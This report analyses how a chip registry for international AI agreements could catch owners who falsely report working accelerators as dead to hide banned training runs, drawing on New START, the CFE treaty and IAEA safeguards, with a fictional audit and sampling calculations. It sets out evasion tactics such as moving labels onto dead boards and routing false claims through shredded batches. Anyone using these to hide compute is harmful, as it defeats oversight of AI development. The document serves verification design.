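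Shavit's example assumes that each chip saves snapshots at random times, once every ten days on average. If an owner used 4,000 of its 100,000 chips for a banned training run, about 95% of the 4,000 would hold at least one snapshot after 30 days. To remove the evidence, the owner would have to destroy about 3,800 chips, more than 50 times the number expected to fail in a month at the Delta cluster's replacement rate. A run on 300 chips would be easier to conceal, because the owner could spread 300 extra losses over a year.

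The registry should hold a copy of a chip's log before it accepts that the chip is dead. An isolated data center could hand over signed copies on a disk every week or so, which would limit any loss of log data to the last few days.

### Cameras, chip-hours and staff

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking chips, because secret data centers may be hard to find. Inspectors would visit known sites, count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none leave. A camera at the exit could show when a module left, but not whether it still worked. An auditor could compare that date with the registry and ask about any module that left without an entry.

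The report also describes "compute accounting", in which a data center shows that its declared work used so many chip-hours that too few remain for a violation. Each chip reported dead reduces the number of hours the owner has to explain. One chip can supply up to 8,760 chip-hours a year, so 1,000 false reports could remove nearly 8.8 million from the annual total.

By Shavit's figures, 314 H100s running at full speed for a year could carry out a training run of about 10²⁵ operations. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would take about 785. At Delta's rate, an owner of 100,000 H100s would expect about 820 permanent failures a year. If the owner reported twice that many, the roughly 820 working chips falsely reported as failed would be enough for such a run.

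*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing, including power sensors, whistleblower programs and interviews with staff. Power sensors would be of limited use for detecting GPUs falsely reported dead. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-GPU server, 100,000 GPUs draw 125 megawatts. If 800 GPUs reported dead kept running in the same building, they would draw 1 megawatt, or 0.8% of the total, which normal changes in workload could easily hide. If the owner had moved them, the sensors in that building would not detect them.

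Staff are a better source of information, because somebody has to remove 800 modules, carry them away and install them elsewhere. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but how well these programs work depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

### Who may declare a chip dead

Shavit's directory needs little more than an ID and an owner. To handle claimed deaths, a registry entry would also need:

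- the board's serial number, the ECID of each compute die and the certificate for the attestation key
- the site, with the date of each move
- the date of the last log entry, and where a copy of the log is
- the status, with the date of each change and the names of those who examined the chip and approved the report
- references to any return, repair or destruction records.

A registry would need more than a single "dead" status for failed chips, because workshops can revive many of them. The table shows one possible scheme, which is inferred from the weaknesses described in earlier sections and is not a published proposal.

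| Status | Who may enter it | Evidence | Can the chip return to "working"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Owner | A recent signature from the chip | Not applicable |
| Reported failed | Owner | End of the log, fault report, name of the examiner | Yes |
| Confirmed failed | Vendor or independent inspector | Test of the module and a match of its identifiers | Yes, after a reported repair |
| Destroyed | Independent witness | Identifiers read beforehand, plus the remains or continuous video | No |
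| Missing | Registry operator | Owner can't produce the chip or its remains | Yes, if it turns up |

Under this scheme the owner can report a chip's failure but can't close the case. Someone must be able to produce the chip until its status is "destroyed". If the owner returns it under warranty, that duty passes to the vendor once the vendor confirms it has received the right module.

The "missing" category is necessary because some honest owners will have no identifiable chips to show. A fire might melt a rack, or a cargo ship might sink with 2,000 GPUs on board. Fire investigators or the shipping company could confirm the accident, but they might not know which chips it destroyed.

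### New START

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. It took effect in February 2011, and in February 2021 the two countries extended it for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). That term ended in February 2026.

Under New START, a missile or bomber that was lost in an accident or damaged beyond repair no longer counted toward the treaty's limits. The country that owned it had to notify the other within five days. The notification form, published by the United States Government, required the weapon's type, location and unique identifier, and the date of the change. A reason was required only "If Necessary", and supporting documents were not required. The other country could request clarification. The earlier START treaty required slightly more information, including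 the circumstances of the loss if known. It allowed an "assumed" date and location, which would suit a missile lost at sea.

The treaty's idea of "beyond repair" included weapons that would be impractically expensive to recover or repair. Cost would be a poor test for accelerators, because a rise in prices can make a scrapped board worth repairing.

New START was stricter when a country eliminated a weapon on purpose. The country had to give notice at least 30 days ahead, and again within five days of starting and of finishing. In many cases it then had to leave the remains in the open for up to 60 days so that satellites could see them, and inspectors could visit for 30 days. The rule on accidents does not seem to have included a similar display period. This was probably tolerable because both countries also watched the weapons by satellite, and a bomber crash is hard to fake. There is no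 such outside evidence for a dead GPU, so the treaty's rules for deliberate elimination are the better model. They also allowed a country to accumulate eliminated items for inspection together, much as an owner of accelerators could keep dead modules in a sealed container.

### The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe treaty

The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) treaty of 1990, now defunct, limited tanks, armored vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Countries above their limits had to get rid of the excess. The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction* of these weapons let them count accidental losses toward the total, on four conditions:

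- The country had to notify all the others within seven days, giving the type of weapon, the date, the approximate location and the circumstances.
- It had to supply documentary evidence, such as an investigation report, within 90 days of the notice.
- If anything about the accident was ambiguous, the loss did not count until the countries had resolved the matter.
- In each category, accidents could account for at most 1.5% of the maximum holdings the country had notified when it signed.

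According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, a commentary on the protocol, inspectors could attend reductions as often as they liked and could not be refused. It is unclear how that right would have worked for accidents, because accidents are not scheduled. The protocol's section on accidents mentions only documents.

The cap would need changes before it suited accelerators. It applied to the whole reduction, not to each year. An owner of 100,000 H100s could therefore claim 1,500 deaths in total, and at Delta's rate would reach that limit through real deaths alone in less than two years. A cap of 1.5% a year would cover all 820 deaths expected each year, but would also allow 680 false claims. It would also be unfair to small owners. An owner of 100 chips could claim only one death a year, but would have about a 20% chance of having at least two.

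A cap would work better as a trigger for fuller inspection. The registry could accept documents and examine a sample of the remains until losses reached the cap. Inspectors would then examine every additional chip, so an honest owner with bad luck would face extra work but not an accusation.

The protocol's rules on deliberate destruction required a country to present each weapon as a "complete assembly", with the specified parts joined together. The commentary explains that this was meant to stop countries from collecting parts of derelict weapons and passing them off as genuine weapons. A similar rule would make a dead accelerator harder to fake, but it would not reveal that a die had been swapped.

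For artillery, the protocol required countries to destroy both the gun tube and the breech, since someone could otherwise fit a spare tube to a surviving breech. An accelerator rule would have to cover both the compute dies and the HBM for the same reason. Countries could keep parts that the protocol did not list, and accelerator owners could likewise keep coolers and power components.

### IAEA safeguards

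The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors regularly verify these accounts with measurements and surveillance at the sites (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

Under the IAEA's standard agreement with countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, the agency itself must find that nuclear material has been used up, has been diluted until it is no longer useful, or has become "practicably irrecoverable" before safeguards on it can end. A country that believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount must send a special report without delay, and the agency can make a special inspection to check the report.

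The table compares the rules on accidental loss.

| | New START | CFE treaty | IAEA standard agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Within 5 days | Within 7 days | Without delay, above an agreed amount |
| Evidence | Completed form, with a reason if necessary | Documents within 90 days | Special report |
| Inspection after an accident | Apparently no specific right | Unclear | Special inspection |
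| Cap on claims | Apparently none | 1.5% of notified holdings in each category | None |
| Who settles a doubtful case | The two countries, by consultation | The member countries | The IAEA |

The IAEA's approach fits accelerators best on the most important point, which is that an inspector decides when a case is closed. "Practicably irrecoverable" is also a better standard than "too expensive to repair". The CFE treaty's deadlines could be added, so that an owner would report a failed or destroyed chip within seven days, supply the file within 90, and keep the remains until an inspector released them. The first deadline would be easier to enforce than it was for tanks, because the registry would already have the date of the last entry in the chip's usage log.

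### Commercial and military secrets

A registry would contain information that companies guard closely, including how many accelerators each developer owns, where they are, and how often each accelerator model fails. NVIDIA does not publish failure rates. Governments would also worry about disclosing similar information about military data centers.

Baker replies that countries have accepted more sensitive disclosures. Nearly all of them disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This shows that governments can reach an agreement despite concerns about secrecy, but it is less reassuring for a company whose competitors would like to know its capacity. Restricting access to the registry would help, although Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information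 and power.

Inspecting dead chips should cause less trouble than inspecting working ones. Shavit suggests that owners could remove the storage drives and send servers to a neutral site, so no inspector enters the data center. A dead module is even easier to send because it is already out of service, but each trip adds a handover to the chain of custody.

### The cost of tracking millions of chips

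Storing the registry would be cheap, since records for ten million chips, at 1,000 bytes each, would take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Most of the cost would come from checking that the entries are true.

Shavit estimates that detecting a training run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in a world with ten million chips would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that means 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. Shavit adds that the number would grow as chips became faster and training became more efficient. Baker's rough calculation for large-scale AI development in data centers likewise puts the direct cost of inspections below or near what countries already accept for nuclear safeguards.

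Inspecting chips reported dead would add to this work. At Delta's replacement rate, 82,000 of the ten million chips would fail each year. Examining them all would take another 82 inspectors, if each could check 1,000 a year. X-rays and ECID readings might halve that pace and double the number to 164. That is a large addition to Shavit's 232, but the agency would still be small. The number would grow in proportion to the stock of chips, unless inspectors examined only a sample.

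### Chips sold before the registry opens

Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them all. Shavit argued that these chips would matter less over time as newer ones became faster. That argument looks weaker now that old accelerators are keeping their value.

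Chips that predate the registry also make false claims easier. An owner who falsely reports a chip as destroyed could present an unregistered failed chip as its remains. An owner could also claim that chips failed before the registry opened, when nobody was keeping records. Suppose a company bought 10,000 H100s four years before the opening date. At Delta's failure rate, about 330 would have failed by then. If the company registers only 8,500 and says the other 1,500 failed, the registry operator should ask for the remains, warranty records or proof of sale. Some honest owners will have thrown all of these away, so the registry would have to list their chips as "missing" at first.

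Baker would handle such gaps by starting with an incomplete system and strengthening it later. Nuclear safeguards began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. Baker reports no known major failures in the strongest systems, but an earlier one repeatedly missed secret facilities because inspectors concentrated on the declared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. A chip registry could have the same weakness if its operator did not look for unregistered chips.

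### Many small parts instead of a few large weapons

New START allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers. An owner of 100,000 H100s would report more than 700 permanently failed chips in a single year. No international body could discuss every failed GPU individually, as two governments can with lost bombers.

However, one GPU matters far less than one bomber. Baker and colleagues are concerned only with computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. Nuclear safeguards have a similar tolerance, because the IAEA aims to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium, rather than every gram. A chip registry could therefore accept a few working chips being falsely recorded as failed or destroyed, provided they were too few to form a useful cluster.

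They could add up, though, over several years or across several owners. An owner with 100,000 chips who falsely reported 0.5% of them dead each year would have 2,000 hidden chips after four years. Shavit points out that a government might force several companies to contribute chips to one secret training run, and suggests that inspectors treat all owners as a single large one. The same reasoning applies to claimed deaths. If the world's ten million chips produced 82,000 claims a year and 5% of them were false, 4,100 working chips would disappear from the registry annually, even if no single owner's total looked unusual.

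## A worked reconciliation of missing logs with dead chips

The following case is fictional. An owner runs 100,000 H100s, each with a usage log. Over a year, 9,000 of the logs end, and the owner claims those chips have died. It says it returned 6,000 of them to the vendor, kept 1,500 on site and sent 1,200 to a disposal firm, which issued certificates of destruction. It cannot account for the other 300. An auditor wants to know how many of the 9,000 might still be running.

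The total alone would justify questions. Avellar cites a combined replacement rate of about 0.45% a year for the Delta cluster's A100s and H100s, and at that rate the owner would have lost only about 450 chips. But the owner could say it bought a bad batch, so the auditor has to test the claims as well as the total.

### Matching the claims with outside records

The auditor starts with the 9,000 logs that ended. Each contains a board serial number, an attestation key and the time of the last entry. The vendor and the disposal firm send their lists directly to the auditor, who also scans the labels in the owner's storeroom. Claims and records should match one to one.

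Avellar describes a similar check for exports, in which an auditor compares license papers with carrier tracking data, waybills and warehouse receipts. Language models could do much of the reading. But people can forge documents, so Avellar expects the check by itself to work only against cheats of low or moderate sophistication.

The table shows what the auditor might find. Its numbers are invented, like the rest of the case.

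| Owner's account | Claims | One clean match | Duplicate | Mismatched identifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to the vendor | 6,000 | 5,640 | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Kept on site | 1,500 | 1,380 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Certified destroyed | 1,200 | 900 | 30 | 50 | 220 |
| Unaccounted for | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 9,000 | 7,920 | 110 | 210 | 760 |

The owner admitted to 300 chips without a record, but the auditor finds 760. Another 320 claims have a record with something wrong with it. Each kind of problem can have an innocent cause:

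- A duplicate is a record that serves more than one claim. The 60 duplicates among the returns rest on 30 warehouse receipts. A chip may have failed, come back from repair and failed again, which makes two claims but only one lost chip. The owner may also have counted a dead module twice to cover for a working one.
- A mismatch means that the vendor received a board under the right RMA number but with the wrong serial number. A clerk may have copied the server's number, or the owner may have sent some other dead board.
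- A gap is a claim with no record at all. The 220 gaps among the destroyed chips come from a certificate that gives only a weight. Among returns, many gaps are a matter of timing. If a failed chip takes 15 days to reach the vendor, about 250 of the 6,000 will be on their way on any given day. The table assumes that the auditor waited a month after the year ended, so that these had time to arrive.

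The auditor also looks for records that match no claim. If the vendor has received a board whose log is still running, either somebody recorded the wrong number or the log comes from a different chip.

### Grading the claims

A claim that a chip died is justified only if the log belongs to that chip, the chip was dead, and it has stayed dead. The next table sorts the claims by how well the evidence supports each condition. "Partly" means the board's serial number matches but nobody has checked the die. The split of the returned chips by test result is also invented.

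| Evidence | Claims | Log belongs to this chip | Chip was dead | Chip stayed dead | What could strengthen the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned, vendor found a fault | 3,900 | Partly | Yes | No | An ECID match and a scrap record |
| Returned, repaired without a test report | 1,200 | Partly | Weak evidence | No | The repairer's parts records |
| Returned, passed the vendor's tests | 540 | Partly | No | No | Nothing, because the chip works |
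| Kept on site with the right label | 1,380 | Partly | Owner's word | Owner's word | An examination |
| Certified destroyed by serial number | 900 | Partly | No | Yes, if the labels were on the right boards | Very little, because the remains are gone |
| Duplicate, mismatch or gap | 1,080 | No | No | No | Finding the chip or a correct record |

None of the 9,000 claims has firm support for all three links. The auditor should put the 540 chips that passed the vendor's tests back on the list of working chips.

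The chips kept on site have some of the weakest paperwork, but they are the easiest to check because an inspector can still examine them. The destroyed chips have certificates that look better, but hardly anyone can now add to that evidence.

### What 450 hidden chips could compute

Suppose that 5% of the claims are false, so that 450 working chips are running somewhere without logs. (This happens to equal the number of real failures expected at the rate Avellar cites, but the two figures are unrelated.)

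Their output depends on their speed and on utilization, the share of top speed that a chip achieves in practice. Assume a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and a utilization of 40%. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the chips could perform

450 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

This requires all 450 chips to run for a full year. If they disappeared at a steady pace over the year of the claims, they would do about half as much computation in that year.

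Whether that is a lot depends on the limit an agreement sets. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposed agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest limit comes from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The 450 chips would reach that limit in about 64 days and the highest one in about 176 years. The draft treaty would also require monitoring of more than 16 H100s, and 450 chips is about 28 times that number.

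The chips would be hard to find later. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centers of about 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-meter shipping container. The 450 chips would fit in five such containers and draw about 450 kilowatts. The 10,000 estimate comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, an inspector who asks to see the dead chip is probably more likely to catch the lie than someone who searches for the working one later.

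### How many dead chips to examine

Ansari compares a registry that follows chips from fabrication to destruction with the accounting of nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors face the same sampling problem, since they cannot measure every container in a plant. They use the formula

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)),

where N is the number of items, d is the number of false ones, β is the accepted chance of missing all of the false ones, and n is the number to examine, rounded up.

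If an inspector picks n of N claims at random, each false claim has a probability of 1 − n/N of going unchecked. The chance that all d false claims go unchecked is therefore about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* calls this the basic formula for sample sizes. An older statistical manual, IAEA (1982), derives it and applies it to a plant with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium. A thief would have to empty 75 containers to steal 1,500 kg, and an inspector would have to check 470 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. The formula is approximate, but Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that it gives a sample at most three items larger than the exact calculation does.

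In the uranium example, the IAEA chooses d by dividing the amount of material that matters by the amount in each item. For chips, an auditor would divide the number of operations that matters by the number one chip can do in a year, about 1.26 × 10²² on the assumptions above. The table applies this method with N = 9,000 and β = 0.05.

| What the hidden chips could do | False claims | Examinations if the inspector recognizes every false item | Examinations if the inspector recognizes one in ten |
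|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations in a year | About 790 | 35 | About 340 |
| 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations in a year | 450 | 60 | About 600 |
| 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations in a year | 90 | 295 | About 2,950 |
| Exceed the draft treaty's 16 H100s | 17 | 1,455 | Not possible |

A 95% chance of detection is stricter than the 20%, 50% and 90% levels that nuclear inspectors commonly use. At 90%, the auditor would need 46 examinations to find at least one false claim if there were 450, and 228 if there were 90.

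If an inspector examines 60 dead chips and finds nothing wrong, the owner is unlikely to have made 450 false claims. But an owner who made 90 would still have a 55% chance of passing.

The last column of the table matters because a false item can look genuine. The IAEA distinguishes the chance of selecting a false item from the chance of recognizing it, and detection requires both selection and recognition. Avellar suggests that inspectors use serial numbers as a first screen and then confirm a chip's identity with a signature, but a dead chip cannot produce one. An inspector who only reads labels would miss most board swaps and some decoys. If an inspector recognizes a share q of the false items examined, the sample has to be 1/q times as large, so an inspector who recognizes one in ten has to examine ten times as many items. At that rate, even examining all 9,000 chips would leave a 17%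 chance of missing all 17 false claims.

This calculation assumes that the inspector's misses are independent. A careful owner can break that assumption by using the same trick for all 450 false claims, such as putting a dead die on the right board. A test that cannot detect the trick will miss all 450. Better tests then help more than larger samples, and 60 examinations that include an X-ray and an ECID reading may reveal more than 600 label checks would.

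The formula also assumes that all items are equally valuable. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, note that this is generally untrue of nuclear material, and it is untrue of accelerators too. An owner with several chip models would hide the fastest. If some chips were 2.5 times as fast as an H100, 180 of them could do the work of 450 H100s, and the sample would have to grow from 60 to 149. To account for this, the auditor can group the claims by model and calculate d for each group.

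### False claims among chips that nobody can examine

So far the calculation has assumed that an inspector can examine any of the 9,000 chips. If that were true, it would not matter where the owner put the false claims. The auditor would examine one chip in 150 from each class: 40 returned, ten kept on site, eight destroyed and two unaccounted for. The IAEA's 1982 manual multiplies the chances of escape in the separate classes:

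β = (1 − n₁/N₁)^d₁ × (1 − n₂/N₂)^d₂ × …

Since n/N is 1/150 in every class, 450 false claims escape with a probability of about 5% however the owner distributes them.

But the auditor can't examine the 1,200 chips that the disposal firm shredded, so n is zero for that class and its factor is 1^d, which is 1 for any d. If all 450 false claims are among the certificates of destruction, the auditor can examine every returned chip and every chip in the storeroom and still find none of them.

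An informed owner would choose this class. Baker and colleagues argue that a rational violator will attack whichever check is least likely to catch them, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. The owner might not need an accomplice at the disposal firm. It could move the labels of 450 working chips to old dead boards and send the boards to the shredder, and the firm would certify in good faith the serial numbers it had scanned.

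Nuclear accounting has the same weakness. Plants record some material as discarded, sent to waste or lost. The IAEA's glossary warns that if nobody verifies these entries, an operator can use them to make the books balance after a diversion. In a chip registry, an operator can do the same by reporting a diverted chip as dead.

The auditor can still put an upper limit on the number of hidden chips. The claims that the auditor cannot examine cover 1,200 chips reported destroyed and 300 unaccounted for. Comparison with outside records adds 180 returns that never arrived and 60 modules missing from the storeroom, for a total of 1,740. If all of these chips were working, they could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. The auditor can lower that figure only by reducing the number of chips that disappear before anyone can examine them, not by sampling more of the other claims.

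### Holding failed chips before destruction

The formula requires a sample from every class, and an inspector can sample a class only while its chips still exist. Owners should therefore keep each failed chip until an inspector has had a chance to select it.

Baker suggests related rules for a treaty on AI chips. Inspectors would attend the destruction of chips, because an owner could otherwise falsely report having melted them. Data centers would also have to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it out. Without that rule, a data center could always say that it had just shipped the chip an inspector wanted to see.

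For failed chips, the procedure could work as follows:

1. The owner reports the failure and puts the module in a sealed store within a day.
2. Each week, the auditor picks serial numbers at random from the new reports.
3. An inspector examines the selected modules.
4. The owner may then return the other modules to the vendor or have them destroyed.
5. If the owner reports a failure but puts no module in the store, the chip continues to count as working.

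At 60 examinations a year, the auditor would select just over one module a week, and at 600, about 12. The inspector would not have to travel for each one. Avellar proposes random return requests for exported chips, in which an owner has 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Avellar would lend the owner a spare chip in the meantime, which would be unnecessary for a dead chip. Staff receiving the chips would need training to recognize swapped serial numbers and replicas.

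The fifth rule removes the benefit of losing a chip. In the hypothetical case, the 300 unaccounted-for chips would stay on the owner's list of working chips, and the owner would have to explain why they produced no logs.

An owner might also present the same dead modules repeatedly. Nuclear inspectors call this trick "borrowing" when two plants pass material between them to have it counted twice. The IAEA counters it by inspecting both plants at the same time. An inspector could simply engrave each dead module after examining it.

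Even when dead modules are held in a store, a witness at the shredder and reports from the vendor are still needed, because somebody could repair a module after it leaves the store.

### What holding would cost

Chips that must go back to NVIDIA could stay in the store for only about a week, because the company wants a failed part back within ten days of delivering the replacement. The owner could hold the other chips for 90 days. The average number of chips in the store is the number of claims per year times the days each chip is held, divided by 365.

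There seem to be no published costs for such a store, so these inputs are assumptions. A pallet holds 40 modules and costs $100 a month to keep in a locked room. Cameras, seals and a part-time custodian cost $100,000 a year. A failed H100 is worth $5,000 on average, since some can be repaired and sold for up to $18,500 while others are scrap. Each year of delay costs the owner 30% of that value, 10% in interest and 20% because old chips fall in price.

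| | Returned | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a year | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Days held | 7 | 90 |
| Average number in the store | 115 | 740 |
| Pallets | 3 | 19 |
| Rent a year | $3,600 | $22,800 |
| Residual value delayed at any time | $0.6m | $3.7m |
| Cost of that delay a year | $0.2m | $1.1m |

Storage, including the cameras and the custodian, costs about $126,000 a year, or $14 per chip claimed dead. The delay costs ten times as much, about $1.3 million, because it keeps $4.3 million worth of failed chips off the market. Together they cost about $1.4 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of the value of the owner's 100,000 chips at the used price and about a sixth of what 450 hidden H100s would be worth.

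The owner presumably thought the 1,200 chips it sent to the shredder were worth little, so the estimate is probably too high for them. The estimate also reflects the inflated number of claims. An owner with 450 failures a year instead of 9,000 would have about 43 modules in the store on average, which would fit on two pallets.

Baker also mentions storing the chips for longer, until they are unusable or obsolete and nobody needs to watch their destruction. That looks impractical for accelerators. Some A100s will still be rented out about nine years after the model's launch, and nine years of claims at 9,000 a year would put 81,000 modules in storage, nearly as many as the owner has in its servers.
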